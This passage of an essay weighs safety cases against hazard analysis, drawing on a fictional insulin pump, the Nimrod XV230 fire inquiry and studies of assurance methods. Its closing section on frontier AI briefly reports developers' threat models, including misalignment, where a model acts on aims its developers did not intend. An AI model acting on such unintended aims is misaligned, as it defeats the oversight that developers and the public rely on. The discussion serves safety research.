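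The author can deal with a challenge by showing that it is mistaken, changing the pump or the argument, adding a confidence argument, adding claims about how people operate the pump, or arranging to monitor for the problem. One challenge to the pump's argument is that the design document may not match the pumps that leave the factory. Hawkins deals with this through a confidence argument about how engineers write and check the document. Another challenge is that users may modify their pumps. The developers reply that they see no credible way to do this and that tests before release show the pumps are tamper-proof. They remove the challenge from the main diagram but keep a record of it so readers can see they considered it.

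In that exchange the developers raised the doubt, judged it and decided in their own favour. An outsider might have asked whether the tests covered a user who leaves the casing alone and sends the pump commands by radio. Hawkins wants outsiders to raise challenges too, because they know of counter-evidence from elsewhere and can spot assumptions that nobody wrote down. But he argues that leaving all the challenges to them encourages developers to think only about the positive side, and delays bad news until changes are expensive.

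He also tells authors to concentrate on significant challenges rather than pile up trivial ones. This is sensible advice, but people who believe their pump is safe will be inclined to judge a challenge insignificant. He plans to have independent developers assess the method, which he has so far applied only to the simplified pump.

### Defeaters and countercases

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call a reason for doubt a defeater. They want authors to search for defeaters systematically and record what became of each, much as safety engineers do for hazards in a hazard log. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the tests may have used an earlier version of the software.

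They also require evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure of how well it does so, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is close to 1 if the evidence would be very surprising were the claim false, and zero if the evidence is equally likely either way. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby prefer rough judgements such as "high" or "low" to actual numbers.

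The reasoning must also meet a stricter standard, in which the lower claims guarantee the one above them wherever possible, rather than merely making it likely. An argument over a list of hazards then needs an extra claim that the list is complete, with its own evidence, so a gap in the reasoning appears as a claim that nobody can support. Authors may stop once they have dealt with every doubt they have identified and no credible remaining doubt would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, accept that some doubts will remain even then. For example, designers may have good reason to build a system that tolerates two faults, but a third may still occur. Somebody has to assess that risk, decide whether to accept it and record the decision.

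Bloomfield and Rushby's most adversarial proposal is the countercase, an assurance case for the conclusion that the system is unsafe. A company could assign this to a different team, which would need only one strong defeater to succeed, much as an attacker needs only one weakness in a computer system. A team working in complete isolation might raise objections irrelevant to the actual argument, so they suggest starting from the main case and treating its claims as targets. In 2020 they described countercases as a new idea they had yet to evaluate in practice.

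### A defeater for the pump

The fictional pump's safety argument includes the claim that an outdated reading cannot lead the software to command a correction dose when blood sugar is near normal and falling. The design relies on the assumption that blood sugar falls by no more than 0.2 mmol/L a minute. Suppose someone proposes the defeater that blood sugar can fall by 0.35 mmol/L a minute after hard exercise.

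Suppose the last reading before a dropout is 15. After 25 minutes, the software allows for a fall of 5, takes the level to be 10, and commands (10 − 6) / 2.5 = 1.6 units of insulin, enough to lower the level by 4. If the level has really been falling by 0.35 a minute, it is already 6.25, and the dose would lower it to 2.25, which is dangerously low.

In the team's dropout test, the last reading is 11, and the software gives no insulin after 25 minutes no matter how fast the simulated patient's blood sugar falls. The pump is therefore just as likely to pass if the assumption is false as if it is true, so the test scores zero on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure as evidence for the assumption. It is still good evidence that the programmers put the formula into the software.

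The team has to look elsewhere, perhaps at glucose records from people who exercise. If falls that fast never occur, the defeater fails and the team records why. If they do, the team could raise the allowance to 0.4, and the software would give nothing in this example. The team could also block all corrections during dropouts. Either change could in turn defeat the claim about high blood sugar.

A good STPA might well have produced the same scenario. But STPA has no step for asking whether a test result could have come out differently, and the search for defeaters adds one.

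### Who does the searching

Leveson's objection is much weaker against an argument written this way. The author has to look for reasons each claim might be false, and the reviewer can see which reasons the author considered. The improvement comes largely from adopting the attitude of hazard analysis, so she seems to have been right that an argument without that attitude is risky.

The people searching for danger may still want to find none. Bloomfield and Rushby think confidence should reflect the number and severity of the defeaters a team has dealt with. A team under pressure could respond by recording many weak defeaters and rebutting them. This would look diligent and might reassure a reviewer more than a plain argument would.

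Outside reviewers can do only part of the search for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent and diligent reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that it is not the evaluators' task to repeat the developers' work or, in general, to examine every detail. Most of the searching therefore falls to the developers, or to a countercase team if the company pays for one. Either group needs time, access to the design and managers who will tolerate bad news, as does a team doing a prescribed hazard analysis.

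Competence matters as much as motive. A team that knows little about living with a pump could challenge every claim in the diagram in good faith and still miss the defeater about exercise, which an engineer who has diabetes and runs in the evenings might think of straight away.

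## Whether the argument comes too late to change the design

A team that discovers a dangerous flaw in a pump just before launch may only be able to add a warning to the user's guide, whereas earlier it could have redesigned the pump. Leveson's July 2020 white paper discusses this problem and alternatives to concentrating on assurance once the design is complete. Describing another of her papers, on the design process, Leveson writes that engineers often find safety problems only after they have settled how the parts of a system fit together, when changes may be "enormously expensive or even infeasible". They then have to rely on operational controls, which she considers less effective and less reliable. She would add a stage between writing the requirements and designing the detailed architecture, in which engineers use STPA to develop an outline design.

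### What a late discovery leaves open

The outdated-reading scenario for the insulin pump shows how delay removes design options. While the pump is still a concept, the designers could connect the sensor by wire, leaving no radio link to drop out. Once they have committed to a wireless sensor, they can still change the dosing formula. After the pump goes on sale, changing the formula means repeating the tests, going back to the regulator and updating every pump in use. If the company has no way to update the pumps, it can only tell patients not to lie on the sensor, an instruction they can't reliably follow while asleep. With each delay, the team has to use controls lower in the order of precedence, which runs from eliminating the hazard down to instructions.

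Software is usually easier to change late than hardware, but earlier decisions limit what it can do. If the sensor does not send the time of each measurement, no update to the pump's software can enable the pump to determine how old a delayed reading is.

These limits apply to every kind of analysis. A team that carried out its first STPA on a finished pump would have the same few options as a team writing its first safety case. Leveson's slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* list starting too late among the faults of safety work in general, along with concentrating on compliance instead of building safety in. Her objection counts against safety cases in particular only if the people who write them tend to start later than hazard analysts do, or are more willing to accept the existing design.

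### The fire hazard on the Nimrod

Both sides cite the safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the RAF had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints his executive summary. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, later examined the safety case's errors in detail in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*.

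Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the investigators relied on photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the fire started at a duct carrying hot air through a compartment beside one of the fuel tanks. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed from another tank during air-to-air refuelling, left through a valve further forward, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into the compartment through joints or seals. An RAF board of inquiry had earlier considered a leaking fuel coupling equally likely. If Haddon-Cave was right, the valve and the duct were working as designed, and XV230, like the airliner at Warsaw, crashed without any component failing.

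The hazard built up over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that took hot air from the duct during flight in about 1979, and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Each modification gave engineers a chance to notice the hazard before they altered the fleet.

### How the safety case missed it

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, after work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun. That work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the Review that Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent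 adviser.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot air duct, was both open and unclassified. The engineers had listed the right hazard, but they hadn't properly assessed it, and they had missed the route by which overflowing fuel could reach the duct. The Military Aviation Authority explains that several of the facts they relied on were also wrong.

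| According to the safety case | On the actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment. | The compartment had neither. |
| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting. | It was routinely in use throughout the flight. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of it was in poor condition. |
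| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours. | Nimrods had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006. |

The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have corrected most of these statements. But those at RAF Kinloss did not know the safety case existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was in a BAE Systems office at Chadderton.

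At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work. Haddon-Cave found that the company had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards were still open or unclassified. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later told the inquest they had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable". He said a higher grade would have led to further action.

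In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, a duct supplying the air-conditioning unit ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have alerted everyone involved. He attributed much of the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as writing down what they already knew.

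### What each side takes from the case

Critics of safety cases say that the people who write them assume the conclusion. Leveson has used the Nimrod to illustrate a culture of paperwork, in which employees write elaborate arguments for a system's safety but do little to make it safe. Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety", a term repeated in the title of a summary of the Review by the consultancy Risktec, *The folly of 'paper safety'*. He also listed faults he considered common in safety cases. Outside consultants often wrote them without having seen the aircraft. For older aircraft, the work could amount to digging through decades of design documents. He called safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why its hazards might make it unsafe. Leveson makes a very similar complaint about confirmation bias.

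Defenders of safety cases point instead to Haddon-Cave's conclusion that if the engineers who prepared the safety case had shown proper skill, care and attention, they would have identified the fire risks and dealt with them, and XV230 would not have crashed. Hawkins takes this to support the view that safety cases are crucial to safety if people use them effectively. On this reading, the hazard analysis was the main failure, because the engineers used poor data, left hazards unassessed and did not ask crews how they used the duct.

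Both inferences go further than the findings. Haddon-Cave established that this safety case was bad and that many others had similar faults, but neither finding compares safety cases with a prescribed hazard analysis. He blamed the "safe anyway" assumption on the aircraft's long record, and he also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, including a target of reducing costs by 20 per cent in five years. The same people under the same pressure could easily have done the tasks in MIL-STD-882E poorly. Under that standard too, a hazard receives less attention when engineers rate it as improbable.

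The defenders' inference has a similar weakness. To find the fire hazard, a competent team would have inspected the compartment, checked the leak records and talked to the crews. All of that is hazard analysis, and it might have saved the aircraft without a structured argument. An argument could have helped expose the imaginary fire suppression system, because its writers would have had to cite evidence that the system existed, and a reviewer could have asked to see the drawing. But the reports already showed that H73 was open, and the reviewers hadn't read them. A diagram of the argument might even have hidden the problem. The Military Aviation Authority repeats Tim Kelly's warning that it is easy to write "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cite the hazard log as evidence when the real position is less tidy.

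It is also unclear which method of hazard analysis would have worked best. An analyst looking only for failures could miss an overflow through a valve that was working correctly. STPA covers accidents in which nothing fails, but its control diagrams show little about physical layout, and fuel running along a fuselage towards a hot pipe is largely a layout problem. AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, advises that an aircraft long in service will probably need a zonal hazard analysis, in which engineers check each compartment for things that are dangerous close together. This method seems to fit the Nimrod's problem best.

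The Nimrod supports the objection about timing less than it seems to. Work on the safety case began more than 30 years after Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct, yet Haddon-Cave thought that a competent one would have prevented the accident. Rerouting the duct throughout the fleet might have been impractical by then, but the RAF could have switched off the air-conditioning unit in flight or suspended air-to-air refuelling. Leveson distrusts operational controls like these, and crews would have had to follow them every time, but either would probably have broken the most likely chain of events. The delay did more harm because three decades of successful flights gave people a reason to expect that they would find nothing wrong. The example also cannot show how well a safety case works when engineers start it alongside the design, because nobody wrote one for the Nimrod in the 1960s.

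### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but write them itself, make them more focused and proportionate, and rename them "risk cases". The new name was meant to remind people that the purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Risktec lists the six principles he proposed, which are that a risk case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

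The new name did not catch on. The Military Aviation Authority requires an "air system safety case", which it still defines as a case that the system is safe. The ministry's guidance for its projects, ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, also keeps the old name. So does the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, although it appends the Review's list of shortcomings. Even Haddon-Cave (2017) used the old name in the title of a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

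Haddon-Cave's other proposals had more effect. Under the Military Aviation Authority's rules, a named person who is accountable for the risk to life must own the safety case of an aircraft in service. The authority also refuses to supply a template, because people could fill one in without thinking. But it acknowledges that safety cases have too often collected evidence without connecting it to the overall claim. Haddon-Cave had complained of much the same fault. Renaming the document a "risk case" would not have fixed it, and the Nimrod team could have rated H73 "tolerable" just as easily under that name.

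### Starting the argument with the design

The usual reply to Leveson is that a late safety case is a misuse of the method. Bishop and Bloomfield wanted the case to develop with the system and continue throughout its life. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) describes leaving the case to the end as a historical practice and agrees with Leveson about much of the damage. Companies had to redesign products, and in extreme cases discard finished ones, because they realised too late that they could not make a satisfactory safety argument. Safety case writers who had no influence on the design had to rely more on probabilities, though a protective design feature would often have been more convincing. By the time they wrote the argument, people had forgotten some of the reasons for the original decisions.

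Kelly's main example is a plant at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England. The designers developed a firm proposal before passing it to the safety department, which found hazards serious enough to rule out a convincing safety case. The designers produced a new design, again without considering the safety case first, and the department found different problems. They reached an acceptable result only on the third redesign, when they took account of the safety case from the outset. The example supports Leveson's view that delay is expensive. It also shows that having to make a convincing case can force a company to change a design, even late and at great expense. Kelly does not say whether an early hazard analysis alone would have worked as well.

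If a company accepts a finished design that does not quite work, it may end up with what Kelly elsewhere calls an "apologetic safety case", in which it concedes that some feature falls short but argues that this is acceptable. For example, the pump's makers might admit that the software can use a reading 25 minutes old but argue that the low blood sugar alarm will wake the patient.

To keep the argument from coming too late to change the design, Kelly recommends three versions of the safety case. The engineers write a preliminary one after defining the requirements, an interim one after the initial design and an operational one just before the system enters service. British defence standards already asked for something similar in the 1990s. One from 1996 said that work on the safety case should begin as early as possible, while there were still opportunities to exclude hazards.

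A preliminary case lists the main hazards and requirements and explains how the engineers intend to argue that the system is safe. It contains little evidence, but describes what they expect to collect. For the insulin pump, it might include the claim that an outdated reading cannot cause an overdose. The engineers would then have to say what evidence could support that claim when a sleeping patient can block the sensor's signal. If they had no good answer, they could choose a wired sensor before building anything.

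In defending safety cases, Habli and colleagues rejected the premise that engineers only ever produce them at the end of development. Hawkins, one of those colleagues, later counted late and paper-only safety cases among the real weaknesses of current practice, and added that a late start increases the pressure to show that the system is safe. The two positions can both be true, because a few early safety cases are enough to refute "only ever", while late ones could still be common. Habli and colleagues say there is great uncertainty about how far practice departs from the published methods.

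The British military's experience suggests that safety cases still started too late after the Nimrod accident. The Military Aviation Authority found in its audits that people understood safety cases poorly, especially while the ministry was acquiring new aircraft. Measures to manage safety in service then often restricted what the aircraft could do. The authority commissioned a study of the problem, which reported in 2016 that industry consistently thought the safety case should exist during acquisition and influence the design.

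The same study also concluded that the earliest sensible point for a safety case was after the ministry had a mature idea of how it would use the aircraft and had identified the hazards of that use. Kelly's preliminary case likewise comes after a first hazard analysis. If Leveson is right that engineers make most safety-related design decisions in the concept stage, they could make many of them before there is any argument to consult. The pump's designers, for example, might choose between a wired and a wireless sensor in their first few meetings. A hazard analysis begun in those meetings could influence that choice, but a preliminary safety case might not be ready until after they had made it.

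## What studies show about each approach

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare similar projects that put the same total effort into safety. Half the teams would spend all of it on hazard analysis and the design changes that follow, while the other half would spend part of it on writing an explicit argument. If twenty companies were developing insulin pumps, researchers could look for dangerous flaws in each group's finished pumps. The total effort has to be equal because a team that writes an argument in addition to its usual analysis spends longer thinking about the pump, and it might find more flaws for that reason alone.

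Reviewers of the field have not reported a study in which two teams assure the same system, one with each approach. Habli and colleagues surveyed the literature in 2021 and found very little serious research on whether the effort that goes into a safety case would do more good elsewhere. They listed the lack of controlled studies among the obstacles. Assuring a system once is expensive, so managers are unlikely to pay for a second team to do it another way. Existing studies mostly compare one kind of hazard analysis with another, or collect opinions on safety cases from people who work with them.

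### STPA against the older techniques

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, including 16 master's students. All had some background in embedded software, but they generally rated their experience of safety analysis as poor.

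The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system, using a different technique for each, so that every technique was used once on every system. For each technique, they had two hours of training and two hours to apply it. At the end of each session, the group agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

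| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The students found the most requirements with STPA but also took the longest with it, and both differences were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that the older techniques seem more efficient, but they measured efficiency by time alone. The students found about 10 per cent more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA, and about 45 per cent more than with fault trees. They considered the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use.

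The experiment has several weaknesses. The shares in the first row add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of the requirements the students wrote down rather than of those the systems needed. A danger that all three groups missed would not affect the score, and a long list of minor requirements would score higher than a short list of vital ones. The types in the second row came partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method. Each technique produced only three lists, one per system, however many students contributed. The researchers were not part of Leveson's team, but one of the people who tried out the experiment beforehand was developing software to support STPA.

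The participants were also all near-beginners. An engineer with twenty years' experience of FMEA might find far more with it than these students did, and might do worse with an unfamiliar method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner planned to repeat the work with professionals. They cite Jung and colleagues, who ran an earlier experiment on two kinds of fault tree and repeated it with eleven industry experts.

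Abdulkhaleq and Wagner summarise a 2014 study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of ARP 4761, a recommended process for assessing aircraft safety that includes fault trees and FMEA. Using STPA, Leveson's team identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations.

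The result gives some support to the idea that STPA would have exposed the flaw in the braking logic at Warsaw, though Leveson's team had the benefit of hindsight. Leveson also invented STPA, and her warning about people who set out to support a conclusion applies to comparisons of methods as well as to safety cases.

### Finding causes and preventing accidents

Neither comparison followed a product into service. A longer list of causes makes a pump safer only if the extra causes would otherwise have hurt someone and engineers correctly change the design to address them.

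Suppose one team writes 44 requirements for an insulin pump and another writes 33. The additional eleven could save lives if one of them deals with the outdated glucose reading, but patients gain little if all eleven concern events that almost never happen. The count is the same in both cases. The engineers who assessed the Nimrod aircraft listed a fire involving the hot air duct as a hazard but left the entry open. A method that identified more hazards would not have helped them resolve it, and might have left them with more open entries.

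Prescribed processes have the same gap in evidence. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out that software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record, but that people know little about whether the standards for that software work, or even what "work" means here. Leveson therefore can't simply credit aviation's record to its prescribed tasks. The Stuttgart experiment gives her a reason to prefer STPA to fault trees when engineers are looking for software problems, but it can't show whether STPA is better alone or with an argument, because none of the students wrote an argument.

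### What people say about safety cases

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed practice in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. It found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases is more effective than regulation without them. It concluded that industries had adopted safety cases because stating the reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit, not because anyone had shown that doing so worked. The reviews were done quickly in early 2011 and could have missed evidence, but the team included Habli and Kelly, who had helped to develop safety case methods and had no obvious reason to overlook favourable evidence.

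NASA published a review the following year. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, looked for the benefits that people attribute to assurance cases, and Habli and colleagues list the seven claims they extracted:

1. Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable.
2. They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
3. They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
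4. They organise information more effectively than conventional methods.
5. They address modern problems of certification.
6. They offer an efficient route to certification.
7. They provide a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

The evidence for these claims came from interviews, in which people described their own experience, and from publications that included very little systematic research. The first claim is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can call a failed safety case unsuitable. The second comes closest to addressing whether an argument reveals dangers that hazard analysis alone would miss. Most of the others are about running a project or satisfying a regulator. For example, a company could use a safety case to establish due diligence for a pump that still gives overdoses.

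In *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, Graydon (2020) built on this work to derive hypotheses that are easier to test. Each is a claim that some kind of argument gives some person more of a particular benefit than an alternative does. For the pump, one might be that a GSN diagram helps an outside reviewer find more flaws in the dosing software than a hazard log does. Researchers could plant a few flaws, give half the reviewers the diagram and the other half the log, and count the flaws each half finds. Such an experiment would address the question Rae raised in 2014, which Hobbs's experiment on notation left open.

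Habli and colleagues have two reservations about such hypotheses. The many hypotheses don't obviously fit together, and they leave out the type of system and the circumstances in which people develop it. The diagram might help with a new kind of automatic pump but waste time on a minor update to an old one, so an experiment on either could mislead people about the other.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people with six to 25 years' experience, including software developers, safety analysts, academic researchers and two assessors from an American federal agency. Seven said that the clear structure of a safety case helped developers and assessors to communicate. Three, including both developers, said that working on one made a team think about safety more rigorously. One analyst said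 that writing an argument down makes people notice their assumptions and ask whether they have evidence for them. Doing so might have exposed the faulty step in the fictional pump's dosing formula.

The interviewees also saw problems, and the one they rated most important was that large safety cases were hard to navigate. Some worried that a manufacturer with so much freedom could overlook or omit a danger, which is much the same as Leveson's complaint. Seven advised starting the safety case early in development.

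Cheng and colleagues approached 45 people, found mainly through personal contacts and safety conferences. Those who agreed to an hour-long interview probably think better of safety cases than most engineers do. The analyst's account is still useful because it describes how an argument could improve a design. But the analyst might have noticed the same assumption by spending those hours on a second STPA, and interviews can't rule that out.

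Wilkinson quotes a more encouraging 2003 report by Vectra Group on the British safety case rules. Vectra found good support for the view that the rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. It attributed this largely to the need to review systems and processes systematically, which some organisations had never done in such a structured way. Opinions about the effect on safety culture were mixed but generally favourable, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

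Wilkinson thinks Leveson should have quoted more of this report, and the report does count against Leveson's suggestion that companies use safety cases to escape hazard analysis. Yet the benefit Vectra describes comes from reviewing a plant systematically for hazards, and a regulator could have required that review without asking for an argument. Defenders of safety cases can answer that companies did the review only because they had to convince somebody with it. The report doesn't show which explanation is right, because it was a literature review of what its title calls "perceived" benefits and disadvantages, and it mostly records what people believed the rules had done.

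### Accident rates offshore

In her 2011 paper, Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases and goal-based regulation, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she cited no source and that the published North Sea figures do not support her claim.

Those figures can't prove the opposite either, because the series Wilkinson refers readers to begins in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced safety cases offshore, and so has no earlier period for comparison. Wilkinson worked on the British regime as a regulator and then led the design of Australia's offshore safety authority, so he is not neutral. But he acknowledges that nobody can easily separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of everything else that changed.

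It is also unclear what Leveson is comparing the offshore rates with when she calls them higher. If she means the rates in aviation or on American submarines, oil platforms face different dangers and might have the worst record under any form of regulation. According to Sujan and colleagues, the adoption of safety cases in Britain's high-risk industries was closely linked to major accidents. Industries with bad records were therefore more likely to get them, so a comparison between industries could make safety cases look harmful even if they prevented many deaths. A comparison over time could instead make safety cases look better than they are. If the rules change just after a disaster, the following years will probably look better whether or not the new rules help.

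Major accidents are also too rare to provide much evidence in a reasonable time. Suppose an offshore industry averages one disaster every 20 years. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 78 per cent if safety cases halved that rate and 61 per cent if they had no effect. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of how well evidence separates a claim from its opposite, which has a maximum of 1, ten disaster-free years would score about 0.12. Minor injuries are common enough to count, but Wilkinson warns that they don't correlate with major accidents, so a platform with few injuries could still have an explosion.

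The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, ran into these difficulties when it tried to evaluate a related reform, which replaced certificates of fitness for offshore installations with a scheme called verification. Researchers tried to compare the costs and benefits of verification with what would have happened if certification had continued. They did not have enough cost data and could not isolate the effects of verification from other influences, so they interviewed people in the industry and compared their opinions instead.

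The evidence from other British industries is no more conclusive. The rules for hazardous chemical plants also require a form of safety case, but a review cited by Sujan and colleagues found no direct evidence that these rules had reduced the risk of accidents. On the railways, safety cases were introduced along with privatisation. Significant train accidents per mile were already declining and continued to decline. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases likely helped sustain that trend through the upheaval. They may be right, but the decline could also have continued without safety cases if privatisation did not make the railways less safe.

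Safety cases also differ so much between industries that a good or bad result would be hard to interpret. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) cites Sujan and Habli for this point, who say that researchers struggle to tell which features of a safety case, or of the culture around it, explain the result. A finding about oil platforms might depend more on how often inspectors visit than on anything in the argument. Leveson's use of the submarine programme SUBSAFE has the same weakness.

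### Rival theories of how safety cases work

To get around some of these problems, *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli et al., 2021) proposes that researchers work out, step by step, how a safety case is supposed to improve safety, and then check whether those steps happen. Most existing claims only link safety cases with an outcome, such as better awareness of risk, without explaining how one leads to the other. If the steps were spelled out, researchers could look for them long before an accident.

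They also want studies to compare rival theories, including some unfavourable to safety cases. They see little sense in the usual scientific approach of testing a theory against the possibility of no effect, because a safety case always has some effect. At the very least, it costs money that would probably otherwise go to another safety activity.

For the insulin pump, a favourable theory might be that engineers notice an unsupported assumption while writing the argument and tell the designers, who then change the pump. An unfavourable one might be that engineers write the argument after the design is settled, its length reassures reviewers, and the company spends less on testing. Researchers could observe a project for a year and record how many design changes began with the argument, who read it, and what work the company cut to fund it. Each theory could well be right about some companies,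 and Habli and colleagues would count that finding as progress. They suggest, for instance, that a study might find a benefit only when engineers expect a regulator to review the case rigorously, or that designers listen only to safety case writers they respect.

One detailed proposal is for a study of aircraft software that would compare three options: a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the records that the DO-178C guidelines require. This comes close to the comparison needed to resolve the dispute. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers better understood and controlled the software's contribution to hazards. They would then count the safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

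Habli and colleagues expect the value of a clearer, more rigorous argument to depend on how new the system is. They think it plausible that such an argument would achieve very little for the wheel-brake software of an ordinary airliner, but it might reduce safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport. If so, Leveson's preference for established tasks could be right for familiar products but wrong for new ones. Even for new products, too much rigour might do harm, because mathematical notation can make an argument harder to discuss and hide doubts that are difficult to formalise.

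They admit that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it, so they recommend starting with detailed case studies of single projects in real companies. These would show how people use an argument, but not what the same people would have achieved without one.

Rae, who had by then left York for Griffith University, discussed the paper in *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work. He praised its three authors as the members of the York group who had been most consistently sceptical about the evidence. But he pointed out that the group had more or less invented the modern safety case and depended on its continued use. When York researchers ask engineers why they write safety cases, the reason may be that York told them to. He also noted that researchers usually ask how to improve safety cases rather than whether anyone should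 write them.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) later interviewed people who had worked on assurance cases about how they assess confidence in them and what stops them from using the available methods. This is the kind of groundwork that Habli and colleagues wanted, but it describes one part of the practice and does not compare safety cases with an alternative. Hawkins, a co-author of the 2021 paper, has since explained how his own method should counter confirmation bias, which gives researchers some steps to check.

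In slides from a talk on whether AI would do any better at assurance, Bloomfield (2025) says his field needs to examine what value it brings. He distinguishes people who produce a good assurance case because they struggle with it from those who do so despite the struggle. These are in effect rival explanations, with different consequences for programs that generate arguments from an STPA. If engineers come to understand a system by struggling to explain it, a program that writes the argument for them removes much of the benefit. But if the struggle is only an obstacle, the program gives them more time to look for hazards.

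Habli and colleagues raised the same possibility in 2021, when they noted that researchers tend to treat manual work on safety cases as a weakness. A fairly small experiment could test it. Several teams would receive the same STPA of an insulin pump, with one serious scenario missing, such as a correction dose given while blood sugar is high but falling fast. Some teams would write the argument themselves, some would check one that a program had generated, and the rest would spend the same number of hours extending the STPA. The researchers would count how many teams in each group found the missing scenario.

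## The same dispute over frontier AI

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, took up safety cases in the mid-2020s. AI researchers have since had much the same argument as Leveson and her opponents, though the behaviour of these models is far harder to specify than that of an insulin pump.

### How safety cases reached AI developers

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explained how a developer could justify deploying a model that could cause a catastrophe. Citing the review by Sujan and colleagues, Clymer and colleagues presented the safety case as a method that six British industries already used. Marie Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI cited the same review when they made a similar proposal later that year. The review showed that safety cases were widely used,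 but it found no empirical evidence that regulation works better with them than without them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. Researchers published templates, including one for an "inability argument", in which a developer argues that a model is safe because it is not capable of causing the harm in question.

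The companies' frameworks identify dangers largely by capability. Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic defines AI Safety Levels, and a model that reaches a given level needs particular safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three "threat models", or accounts of how a catastrophe could come about: misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend), the automation of research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. A list of capabilities shows what a model could do, but not how harm would arise in the company's own operations. For misalignment, Anthropic also assesses specific pathways to harm.

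### Criticism from defenders of safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at York, where Kelly and his colleagues developed GSN. They want AI developers to write safety cases, but they object that AI researchers have adopted the name and left out much of the practice. The researchers justify safety cases by their use in other industries, which is a good reason only if the researchers also adopt the techniques those industries rely on.

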